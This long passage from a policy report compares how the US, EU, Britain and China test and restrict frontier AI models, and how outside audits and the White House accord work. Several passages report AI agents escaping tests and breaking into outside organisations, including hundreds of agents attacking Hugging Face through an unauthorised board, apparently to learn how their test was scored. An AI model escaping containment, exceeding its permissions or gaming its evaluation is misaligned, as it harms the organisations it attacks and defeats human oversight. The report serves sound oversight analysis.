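CAISI, renamed CAISSI in the autumn, is in a weak position to resist pressure from either direction. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). Britain also has far fewer leading developers to test.

CAISI has no permanent head. It hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, its parent body, is now also acting director. An acting head with another large job is less able to defend the staff's findings against a senior official, though the turnover alone doesn't prove political interference.

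CAISI still isn't publishing its research. Officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but informal reporting makes interference harder to detect. Changes to a formally submitted report can be found by comparing the two versions, whereas there may be nothing to compare if an official phones a tester before she has written anything and says that a finding would be unhelpful.

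Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, sees a wider shift towards secrecy and executive discretion. He points to the leadership of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which includes Emil Michael, the official who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

Others think closeness to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June lend this some support, since officials acted on Amazon's warning and apparently not on CAISI's own tests. The centre's independence is not much use if officials don't consult it, and testers with direct access to the White House might have told them within hours how serious the jailbreak was.

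CAISI could advise the president without giving him control over its findings. It could brief the White House first and still publish its results on a fixed schedule, with secret details removed. More money would help it repeat disputed tests, but a budget that depends on the president's goodwill could also make staff reluctant to disappoint him. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company has a commercial interest in credible government tests, though a stronger CAISI could also scrutinise it more closely.

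### How to tell a technical judgement from a political one

Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, and Michael's risk assessment is dated the following Monday. A technical judgement normally comes before the decision that relies on it. In an emergency, officials may have to act first, but they should then be willing to reverse the decision if the assessment doesn't support it.

It also matters who does the assessing, because someone trying to win a negotiation has an interest in how dangerous the other side appears. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over this work in a reorganisation, but Lin found no rule change that allowed this.

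Officials acting on a technical finding can usually explain what would change their minds. They might say a company can sell its model again once a classifier blocks 99% of attempts at a particular attack. A demand for "trust" or "cooperation" is much harder to satisfy, because the official alone decides when the company has done enough.

Another warning sign is when officials change their reasons after being challenged. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. One change doesn't prove bad faith, because people correct honest mistakes. But if officials drop their main reason and keep the same penalty, that reason probably wasn't why they imposed it.

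Outsiders can also compare how officials treat similar companies. If officials restrict one developer's model because of a jailbreak, they should be able to explain why another model with the same weakness and similar capability stays on sale. They may have a good reason that is secret, such as evidence that a foreign spy agency is already using the first model. They could then show the evidence to a judge or a congressional committee without publishing it.

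None of these signs shows whether the finding is correct. Officials can be right that a model is dangerous even if they hate the company that made it, and they can misread a test without any political motive. To check the finding, someone else should repeat the test. Evaluators could run the same attacks on several companies' models and have graders judge the answers without knowing which company made each model.

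## How the European Union, Britain and China divide the decision

Evaluators in other countries could repeat a disputed American test only if they have access to the model. The European Union can demand access by law, Britain has to ask for it, and China checks models before companies offer them to the Chinese public.

| Question | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The developer; the Commission can demand access and test too | The developer; UK AISI, if the developer agrees | The developer or a firm it hires, then the internet regulator |
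| Who sets the threshold? | The law decides which models it covers; developers decide how much risk to accept, and the Commission can challenge them | The developer | The government, mainly through standards for content |
| Who can restrict a model? | The Commission, within the EU | Nobody has a power designed for frontier models | The internet regulator, for public services in mainland China |
| Who hears an appeal? | The Court of Justice of the EU | UK AISI makes no release decisions to appeal against | Higher agencies and the courts, both under Communist Party leadership |

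### The EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act's definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers large-scale harm from the most capable models, including harm to public health and public security. A model's hacking ability can therefore count as a systemic risk.

Under *Article 51* on the European Commission's website, EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of chips performing 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second would pass that mark in about 29 days. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The Commission should therefore hear about most large models before their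 release.

A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This matters because a small model trained on a larger one's answers can be dangerous even if its training took far fewer operations.

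Crossing the threshold gives a developer more duties, but it doesn't mean the model is too dangerous to sell. The developer is the first to judge whether it is. Most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, according to the European Commission. Under the code, they decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They also send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

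The code also requires companies to divide responsibility for risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: owning a risk, overseeing it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This makes it harder for an executive who wants to launch a model to be the only person judging how dangerous it is.

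### What the Commission can do to a model

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92*, published on the European Commission's website, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer hasn't provided enough information to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand up to the same access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including its parameters and source code. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. A developer that could watch a test might learn which weaknesses to fix before the next one and leave similar weaknesses in place.

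The Commission can ask a developer for better safeguards after an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", according to *Article 93* on the European Commission's website. Although the Act calls these "requests", a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101* on the same website. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion.

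Even so, the Commission can't switch off a model itself, and a large fine might not force a company to withdraw it. If European sales of the model brought in 10% of the company's revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would cost less than giving up those sales for a year. Open defiance still seems unlikely, because the company would risk further fines and lose customers' trust.

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A jailbreak like Amazon's would show that a safeguard had failed, but a developer can comply with the Act and still have imperfect safeguards. To move as fast as Washington did in June, the Commission would have to argue that the developer had failed in its duty to assess or reduce the risk.

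Developers also get more procedural protection than Anthropic had in June. Before fining a company, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply, and let it see the evidence, with some limits for confidential material. The Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

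The implementing regulation does not give developers the same 21 days before an interim measure, and it sets no limit on how long one can last. A developer could also challenge the regulation by arguing that the Commission gave itself a power the Act does not contain, since Articles 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that it already has the power to restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to use that power in an emergency.

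### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

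Some questions covered copyright and training data, and others covered how companies secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor customers after release. The Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model for failing to comply, although the document was called a "Simple request for information".

The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that broke into outside organisations last summer. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

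Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It may not, because some happened during testing, and the European Commission says the Act exempts research and development before a model's release. Article 55, however, requires developers to reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Reading the Act to cover testing better fits its purpose, since an agent that escapes from a test can do the same damage as one on sale. But that reading is harder to apply to a model that the developer never sells in Europe.

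The AI Office may also struggle to use its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter described by Uuk, the signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

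### National security stays with the member states

The AI Act covers risks to public security, but it leaves national security to the member states. The Act also exempts AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. If the French army built a targeting system on a commercial model, that system could be exempt, but the developer would still have duties for the model it sold to everyone else.

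This division causes trouble when a model on general sale is also a security threat. Suppose French intelligence intercepts evidence that a hostile state is using a chatbot to plan attacks on power stations. The agency can't remove the chatbot from the EU market. The Commission could, but it doesn't have the intercept, and the EU treaties allow France to withhold information if sharing it would harm essential French security interests.

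France could try to block the chatbot at home. But Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* explains that the Court of Justice has long attached conditions to governments' national security claims, so France would probably have to defend the ban in court. Conversely, if the Commission withdrew a model from sale, France might still want its military cyber defenders to use it, and a system supplied only to them could fall within the exemption.

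The US government can combine the NSA's classified information with the Commerce Department's legal powers because both agencies answer to the president. In the European Union, national agencies hold the classified information, while the Commission has power over the market. This separation makes it harder for one leader to punish a company in the name of security, but it could also delay the response to a real threat.

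### Britain and Germany

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to demand access to a model or block its release. If it found a serious danger, it could tell the developer, publish a warning or alert other parts of government, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

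UK AISI got better access than the Commission despite lacking legal power. By May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, UK AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview directly. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to the model, although OpenAI had offered it GPT-5.5 Cyber. Developers may find it easier to trust a technical partner that can't fine them. But the comparison doesn't show that voluntary access works better in general, because UK AISI's experience probably helped too and the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers.

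In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

Germany decided in June 2026 to found its own AI institute. It could help Germany judge the security risks that the EU leaves to member states, and provide technical advice that doesn't come from a developer or the US government. The Commission would still regulate general-purpose models in the EU market.

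### China's checks before release

China requires companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities before they offer many AI services to the public. The requirement is in Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. It applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category broad enough to include most public chatbots.

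*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from a national standards committee, explains what the assessment involves. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The company must check its training data and build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including content that undermines "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of other people's rights. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

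The 2024 document sets numerical pass marks. When assessors draw 1,000 questions from the bank, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They also draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A model could therefore answer 15 of 300 such questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but a single answer could do much more harm if it gave someone the missing step in making a weapon.

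Officials then test the model themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that they ask it batches of questions, many of them politically sensitive. An employee at one company said it had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months. American critics of the White House's review have the same complaint about informal licensing, although Chinese law makes the process compulsory.

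Chinese officials' idea of "national security" is also broader than American developers' definitions of dangerous capability. The measures prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state or damages its image, but they don't set a threshold for a model's ability to break into computer networks. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the country's standards committee updated in September 2025, discusses cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control, but it is only guidance. Passing the mandatory review is therefore stronger evidence that a chatbot follows Chinese content rules than that its underlying model is safe.

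The rules also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company could publish an open-weight model for foreign users without the registration that a domestic chatbot needs. The authorities can order a company to suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious, and they can have foreign services blocked. Companies can challenge agencies in court, but judges under party leadership are unlikely to be a strong check on a decision that the government describes as a matter of national security.

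### When Washington decides

The June order against Fable 5 cut off foreign customers even though their own governments had found no reason to ban it. The European Commission began assessing the effects, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Europeans could still use other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, but the Commission had no way to restore Fable 5.

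Under the AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to withdraw a model from Europe, but it can't make an American company supply one that American law forbids it to export. The same is true of Britain and China. When several governments have power over a model, a customer can use it only if none of them objects.

European governments could retaliate through trade policy. The EU has a law against economic coercion, which allows measures such as tariffs when a foreign government uses trade to force a policy change. The law would have been a poor fit for the June order, because Washington was not publicly demanding a change in European policy and American customers lost access to the model too.

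The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collects researchers' proposals for reducing Europe's dependence. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants joint investment in European models and chips, following the example of the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could build a competitor to Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, and back them with credible trade threats.

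Röttger's plan could work sooner, but a contract with Anthropic does not bind the Commerce Department. The plan would depend mainly on the trade threats, which might fail if American officials believed the danger was real. European models would give Europe more control, but Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen points out that Europe lacks the necessary data centres and electricity. For a hospital or bank, keeping a second supplier ready is a more practical precaution. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would also let it keep working after a foreign shutdown, though the model might be less capable and the institution would have to provide its own safeguards.

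After the controls ended, foreign governments still had no formal role in the arrangement between Anthropic and the US government. Besides coordinating releases with the US government, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to federal officials immediately, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). US officials could therefore learn of an attack on a European company before European governments do.

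### Sharing test results and warnings

Allied governments already share some technical work. Britain and the US jointly assessed Kimi K3, and both have run joint tests with the EU and several other governments through a network of institutes founded in 2024. This work helps evaluators agree on methods, but it doesn't give one government a say in another's decision, as UK AISI's loss of access to Fable 5 showed.

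The EU has the clearest rules for incidents. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice gives its signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn of their model's involvement. If Australia had had a similar rule, the Medicare intrusion could have been reported in August instead of September.

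In late September, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the US and China announced a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Reuters, the next exchange was due by November.

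Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning would give them another explanation and help them contain the agent. They would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Technical records would make the warning more credible, but they could also reveal how the model works or which security flaws it exploited.

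A warning could also come too late. OpenAI took about a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a government facing what looked like a foreign attack on its electricity supply might respond sooner than that.

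## Outside auditors and the companies' accord with the White House

Governments get most of their information about a model's behaviour from its developer, and they often can't tell whether it is complete. An outside auditor, who works for neither the company nor the state, could check it. In September 2026 six American technology companies promised the White House that they would bring in such auditors. Illinois and California have passed binding laws on the subject.

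### How an audit works

An audit compares what an organisation does with a standard and produces a report that other people can rely on. The best-known kind is the financial audit, and American lawmakers tightened the rules for it after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for the company, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put independent board members in charge of choosing the auditor, restricted what else the auditor could sell to the client, and created a body to inspect audit firms.

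The White House accord borrows some of this design but leaves much of it out.

| Step | Financial audit of a listed US company | AI audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the auditor? | Independent directors choose; the company pays | The company hires the auditor |
| What may the auditor see? | The company's books and records; executives who mislead the auditor break the law | Not specified |
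| What is the standard? | Public accounting rules | Whether the company's controls operate "as intended"; the companies will work on common standards |
| Who gets the report? | The directors, the shareholders and the public | An independent committee of the board |
| What follows a bad finding? | A published opinion that can alarm investors and attract the regulator | The committee has to make sure the company fixes the problem |

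The standard matters most, because a company can pass an audit of weak controls if they work as designed. Suppose one developer designs a classifier to block 90% of harmful requests, and it blocks 91%. Another aims for 99.9% and achieves 99.5%. Only the first classifier works as designed, but it lets through 18 times as many harmful requests as the second.

Auditors' access to records also matters, because they usually check only a sample, which works well for common failures but can miss rare ones. If an auditor found no mistakes in a random 60 of the 10,000 safety alerts handled in a year, staff could still have mishandled almost 5% of the alerts, at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding no mistakes in 300 would lower that limit to about 1%.

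Rare events are much harder to find by sampling. Anthropic had to review 141,000 test runs to find its models' break-ins. If three of those runs had contained break-ins, an auditor who sampled 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any. An auditor of AI systems therefore needs software that can search all the records and a company willing to hand them over.

### The accord of 29 September

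President Trump and executives of the six companies signed the accord after a meeting at the White House. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

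The accord fits on one page. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company commits to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
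2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer covers more than the government's pre-release review, which has a threshold only for cyber capability. It also covers what a model does unasked, which became a pressing concern after the summer's intrusions. But the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back, and it does not require the auditor to tell the government or the public about a serious finding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. An auditor could therefore warn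 the board that a model was unsafe, and the company could release it without breaking any written term of the accord, as long as the company was working on the problem.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law as the technology develops, and that they would carry them out whether or not that happens.

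The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that President Biden negotiated similar voluntary commitments with AI companies in July and September 2023. The 2026 accord is more specific about who inside a company should check whom, which makes a broken promise easier to recognise.

Breaking a promise made in the accord could also have legal consequences, even though the accord is not legally binding. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements that affect a share price. A company that advertised an independent audit it never had would run both risks, but one that hired a lenient auditor and described the result accurately would not.

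The promise to meet regularly and agree on standards carries a different legal risk, because competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. An agreement on how to test for a dangerous capability seems fairly easy to defend, since it need not affect prices or output, but agreeing to delay releases until everyone passes the test would be much riskier without a law that allows it.

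### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force led by Jay Clayton, who once headed the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, Carter (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

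Trump presented the task force as a sequel to the accord, but his announcement gave it no stated authority. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the first documents that gave it a role in enforcing the companies' promises. Clayton said the group would look at existing law and consider what Congress could do. He compared its task with finance, where regulators and the industry worked out models of risk together. The comparison makes the accord look stronger than it is, since financial regulators can inspect a bank and penalise it if the joint work fails.

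According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started its 120-day term. The term therefore ends around 12 February 2027. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", which is the closest of the three to auditing.

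Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, and Michael is building the system for reporting incidents. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, poor corrective action or a failure to take responsibility. The first incident they took up involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, as Stan reported. But participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so officials would have to use existing powers to punish a company.

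On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will work with Clayton's. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who compromise American AI. It therefore deals mainly with people who attack or misuse AI, while the accord deals with whether developers control their own models.

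On 3 December members of Clayton's task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates. The White House statement, as CNA quotes it, uses firmer wording for some of them than for others:

| Date | What the companies undertook |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | They agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, and to announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
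| 31 January 2027 | They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Companies that had no auditor on 3 December had four weeks to find one, and the auditor may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, so at its first meeting it can check whether a company has written them but can hardly tell whether they work. The task force's period ends 12 days later. It will probably have to base its recommendations on the companies' plans, because the auditors will have had little time to test anything.

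Still, the meeting improved on the September text, which had no dates. By early January, outsiders will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. A company that refuses to answer, or names a firm that also advises it on AI, will give them reason for doubt.

In the same statement, officials and companies reaffirmed the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Some of those companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion. An independent auditor with the right expertise could examine it, but the accord covers only companies' controls over their models.

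### What the states require

Three states have laws that go further than the accord in different ways. Only Illinois's SB 315 requires companies to undergo outside safety audits, which must take place annually from 2028.

An annual audit suits controls that stay in place from one model to the next, such as a monitoring team or the security around a model's parameters. It suits individual models less well, because customers could have moved on from a flawed model before the audit takes place. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Auditors could reduce this problem by also checking how a company decided on each release during the year.

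California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with AI auditors. Crowell & Moring describe the state's new laws as creating a process to validate these auditors. An early draft of AB 1405 would have required them to enrol with a state agency and let people report an auditor's misconduct there. The first version of SB 813 offered developers a partial defence in lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their models. That defence might persuade more companies to seek certification than a request alone, but it would also give them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

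New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on disclosure to the state. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not require an outside audit, so the state depends on the developer to recognise and describe an incident.

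The state laws could complement one another. An auditor validated in California could carry out an Illinois audit and use New York incident reports to decide what to examine. But the laws could conflict if states defined "serious incident" or "independent auditor" differently. A company would then have to prepare several versions of the same evidence, which is the best argument for a single federal standard.

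In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to form a group that would challenge state AI laws in court. The order aims to protect AI companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of varying state laws. But neither an executive order nor a voluntary accord can cancel a state law.

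Congress could displace the state laws with a statute, and it has bills before it that would do so. Without a statute, the federal government would need to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. One likely claim is that a state burdens business nationwide by regulating products made elsewhere. That claim became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers in other states must house pigs if they sell the pork in California. Illinois could similarly argue that it only sets conditions for companies that do business in Illinois.

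### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators from outside organisations, who would work inside a company while it trains and tests a model. These evaluators can ask questions before the company makes a decision, whereas an auditor who visits once a year sees only what the company has kept. Amodei committed Anthropic to the proposal without waiting for rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also admit such evaluators.

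This would address a problem that better reports can't solve. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased system, before an auditor would have had a launch to approve. An evaluator who could see the test's setup and records might have noticed that the agents could get out. American bank regulators similarly have examiners who work full-time at the largest banks.

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day come to depend on them for information and may start to share their assumptions. Bank regulators move examiners to other banks every few years for this reason, but AI evaluators may have few other companies to move to. Evaluators also need to be able to report concerns outside the company, but a strict confidentiality agreement may let them tell only executives who already know.

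Since September both companies have also signed the accord and accepted the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor. It is unclear how far either has got with embedding evaluators. An embedded evaluator could count as the accord's external "auditor or evaluator", but a company could also meet that commitment with someone who visits once and reads documents. To judge the September pledges, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, which systems they can see and whether they can publish without permission.

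### What METR could establish

METR's review of the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what outsiders can learn with good access. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published the review on 26 August 2026, the same day that OpenAI and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published their own reports. OpenAI had concluded about five weeks earlier that its agents were probably responsible.

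METR described its investigation as brief and confined it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It found that there were about 1,200 agents, that around 700 had joined the attack, and that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Someone outside the company could not have produced those figures from Hugging Face's evidence alone, because much of the evidence was in the agents' records.

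METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This finding is less certain than the message count, which another investigator should be able to reproduce from the same records. Investigators have to infer a motive from what the agents wrote as they worked, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its actions. The finding is still useful, because a badly designed test and a model trying to cheat would need different fixes.

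METR investigated one event, whereas an auditor would have asked whether OpenAI had followed its own containment rules, who had approved the test, and whether other tests had the same weakness. METR's findings about the agents' conduct don't answer these questions, and METR could not have forced OpenAI to hand over records. Its review is good evidence that outsiders can reconstruct an incident when the company cooperates and the attack is already public, but a company with an undisclosed incident has much less reason to invite anyone in.

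### Dependence on the client

Professional auditors are among those asking for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of rules about auditors a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and could gain business from rules that exclude cheaper rivals, but their argument is sound. If a developer can choose between an auditor who needs three months and full access and one who needs a week and a questionnaire, the second will be cheaper and less likely to find anything.

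An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much an auditor's independence matters. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a developer has good control of its agents.

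The six signatories could copy this by paying into a fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. The White House would be a poor choice, because an official who picks a company's auditor could use that power to reward or punish the company. A state agency or an independent body could assign them under published rules. Even without a fund, companies could make it harder to dismiss an auditor by announcing any dismissal and letting the auditor publish a reply.

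### Too few auditors, and none with the secrets

Established audit firms have plenty of people who can check whether a company restricts access to a model's parameters or responds to alerts. Far fewer people can tell whether a model is hiding an ability or recognises that it is being tested, and AI developers want to hire them too. Suppose six companies each released four important models a year, and a specialist team needed six weeks to review each one. The 24 reviews would take 144 weeks of work, enough to occupy three teams all year, not counting any work on incidents or state audits. Even three teams could be hard to staff, because their members would have to be independent of all six companies.

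One way to stretch the supply of specialists is to have ordinary auditors check the controls, so the specialists could spend their time on the models that seem most dangerous. But an ordinary auditor's report should not reassure anyone about questions only a specialist can answer.

Auditors' lack of security clearances is harder to get around. The NSA's test of cyber capability is classified, so an auditor without clearance can't see the tasks or check whether a model came close to the threshold. The auditor also can't assess a claim that a foreign intelligence service is using a particular jailbreak. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, and an audit firm that began a similar process in December 2026 would finish in about June 2028.

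Auditors without security clearances could still confirm that a company gave officials the right version of a model, that the classified test took place, and that the company made the changes officials asked for. They could check much more on biological and chemical risks, where developers publish their thresholds, though some of the evidence would be too dangerous to share widely. But if officials and a developer disagreed about a secret result, as they might after another order like the one in June, these auditors could not tell who was right.

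## Proposed laws and the arguments over who should decide

People can agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about releasing it, because they count different losses and benefits. In a hypothetical example, releasing a model earns its developer 1 unit and benefits society, including the developer, by 1.5 units. A catastrophe would cause 200 units of losses, and the developer would bear a tenth of them through lawsuits and lost business.

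A developer that considers only its own gains and losses will release the model if the risk of catastrophe is below 5%, because 5% of its 20-unit loss equals its 1-unit gain. A decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses will release it only if the risk is below 0.75%, because 0.75% of the 200-unit total loss equals the total gain of 1.5 units. An agency that expects blame for a disaster but little credit for a useful product might count only a fifth of that gain, or 0.3 units, which lowers its limit to 0.15%.

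If everyone agrees that the risk is 2%, the developer releases the model even though society can expect to lose 2.5 units. If everyone agrees that it is 0.5%, the agency blocks the model and society misses an expected gain of 0.5 units. With these numbers, the developer's worst mistake leaves society 8.5 units worse off, compared with only 1.2 units for the agency's. But the agency might make its mistake far more often, since most new models are probably not very dangerous.

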